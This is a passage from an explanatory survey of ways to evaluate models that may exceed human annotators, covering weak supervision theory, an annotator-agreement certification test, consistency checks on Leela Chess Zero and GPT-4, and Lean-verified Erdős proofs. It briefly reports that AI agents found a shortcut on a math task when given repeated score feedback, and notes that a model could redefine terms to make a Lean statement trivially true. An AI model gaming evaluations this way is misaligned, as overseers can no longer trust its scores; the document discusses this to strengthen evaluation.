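Part of the test data came from RM-Bench, where Land and Bikel's method flagged about a third of the hard chat items. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, so a method that reproduced systematic label errors would have looked like an improvement. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the agents did find a shortcut on a math task, where the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct.

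Reliable labels are still needed when a model learns from several weak supervisors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) studied students that learn from several supervisors by linear methods, such as ridge regression. They proved that disagreements between the supervisors give no information about an error they all share.

In one of their examples, the same predictions fit two possible truths. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor under one truth and worse under the other. Without any true answers, no procedure can guarantee a better than 50% chance of identifying the actual truth. The number of true answers needed to choose between supervisors depends mainly on the number of supervisors and how their predictions differ, rather than on the student's complexity.

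### Certifying a model from annotators' agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a test for whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when the true answers are unknown. The test calculates an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate.

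The rate at which annotators agree sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely to be right on items another annotator gets right as on items overall, which is plausible if some items are hard for everyone. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If two equally accurate annotators agree on 81% of items, each can therefore be right on at most 90%, the square root of 0.81.

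For *K* annotators, the limit is

average accuracy ≤ √[(1/*K*²) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(annotators *i* and *j* agree)].

The sum also pairs each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement and raises the limit. With five annotators who agree with each other on 81% of items, the limit is 92.1%. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter approximation that leaves out these self-pairs and gives 90%.

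The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the annotators' combined answer, such as a majority vote. In the earlier notation, this agreement is *a* + *b*, while the model's true accuracy is *a* + *c*. The limit is valid only if *c* is at least as large as *b*, meaning that where the combined answer is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the mistake. Xu and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the model is at least as likely to give the true answer on those items as any particular wrong one.

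They applied the method to SNLI, where models identify how two sentences are logically related, and to two versions of SST, where models judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table shows the most accurate model they listed for each test.

| Test | Annotators' upper limit | Tighter approximation | Model's lower limit | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
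| SST, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SST, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | – |

The confidence figures account for chance in the choice of test items but assume that both assumptions hold. They also use the tighter approximation. With the stricter limit of 90.4%, the same formula gives only about 70% confidence on SNLI. The low confidence figure for five-class SST doesn't show that the model is worse than people, because the model's true accuracy could be well above its lower limit.

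Mistakes that annotators share make the test harder to pass, because they raise the annotators' agreement and therefore their upper limit. The test becomes easier to pass when the model shares the annotators' mistakes. A model that had memorized every majority vote, including the wrong ones, would have a lower limit of 100% and pass easily.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet come close enough to this extreme to violate the assumption. In Kisel and colleagues' data, EVA-02 repeated about three fifths of the original labels that annotators replaced. If the new labels are correct, EVA-02 was right on at most two fifths of those images, and its score on the original labels is not a safe lower limit on its accuracy for these classes.

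Labels are even less suitable if reviewers checked only the ones the auditing model disputed, because even after a perfect review, every wrong label that remains is one the model agreed with. Anyone using this method should therefore use the annotators' original answers, without any revisions prompted by the model.

The method needs separate answers from several annotators, but many benchmarks publish only one label per item. Xu and colleagues recommend having more annotators than classes, which is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They confirmed both assumptions on two simple tasks, each with 100 images of colored shapes, where counting the objects gave the true answer. For real tasks, they advise collecting a small set of true answers to check the assumptions. A model that passes has beaten only the average annotator, so a specialist could still be more accurate.

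### Looking for contradictions

A reviewer who can't judge an answer may still notice that it contradicts another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested models on sets of related questions whose true answers must follow a known rule. For instance, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

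"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In positions with no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its rating changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. A novice can recognize these inconsistencies as mistakes. Eight times as much search reduced their number only by a factor of three to seven.

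Checking a model's answers for consistency can put an upper bound on its accuracy without any gold labels. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photos, each showing a single ImageNet object, and their mirror images, and gives different answers for 30 of the pairs. At least 30 of its 2,000 answers must be wrong, so its accuracy is at most 98.5%. If a photo shows both a desk and a monitor, different answers don't imply an error, because both could be right.

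A contradiction between a model's answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Passing the consistency check is even weaker evidence. A classifier that calls a feather boa "quill" in both a photo and its mirror image is consistent but wrong both times. Errors shared across answers can easily pass, because a pattern learned from the training labels may produce the same answer every time.

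Training a model to pass a particular check may not make it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between its answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but those between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These figures are for a 2023 model, but it is just as important to test newer models with rules they weren't trained or prompted to follow.

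### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a model can prove its answers to questions nobody has yet answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

The model can't gain a point by repeating an annotator's mistake, because there is no recorded answer to match. A program called Comparator checks that the model has proved exactly the required statement, using only Lean's standard axioms, and that the proof passes Lean's core proof checker. Without these checks, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Evaluators still have to trust the checking software.

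Translating the conjecture into Lean still requires human judgment. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from a public library and produced the other 18 with an automated pipeline. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, reviewed each of those 18. A faithful translation can be hard to define. In earlier work on Erdős problem 741, an AI agent disproved the statement under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open. A correct proof of a mistranslated statement would earn a point even though it answers the wrong question.

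An accepted proof is strong evidence, but we learn much less from a failed attempt. A model may find a correct argument and be unable to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's library. It may also reach the $300 limit on each attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the conjectures under these rules, and the other four models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Models trained after that date may have seen those solutions, so a fair comparison would need to exclude the solved conjectures.

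This method doesn't work for most test sets. For example, Lean can verify a theorem about prime numbers but not that a photo shows a feather boa.

### Evidence from outside the test item

Evidence that comes from neither the model nor the annotators can help resolve some disputes. For example, Volkov and colleagues traced the "Saharan horned viper" photo to a biologist in Utah. Sidewinders live in the deserts of the American Southwest, so the photo's origin supports changing the label to "sidewinder" without relying on anyone's ability to identify the snake by sight. The origin isn't conclusive, since the biologist could have taken the photo while traveling or photographed a captive animal. A dated field record would be better evidence.

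Later events can also settle a dispute. Researchers can score a forecast once its date has passed, and they can test a chess program by having it play whole games. But game results don't show which individual moves were mistakes. Some outcomes also can't be observed. Fluri and colleagues note that if a court jails a suspect because of a prediction that the suspect would reoffend, nobody can check that prediction.

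Researchers can use outside evidence to measure shared errors only if they also look for it on items that nobody disputes. They could randomly sample undisputed ImageNet photos and try to trace each one to a photographer who had identified its subject. Many probably have no traceable source. Those that do may come disproportionately from specialists, whose pictures could be easier to identify or could already appear with captions in a model's training data.
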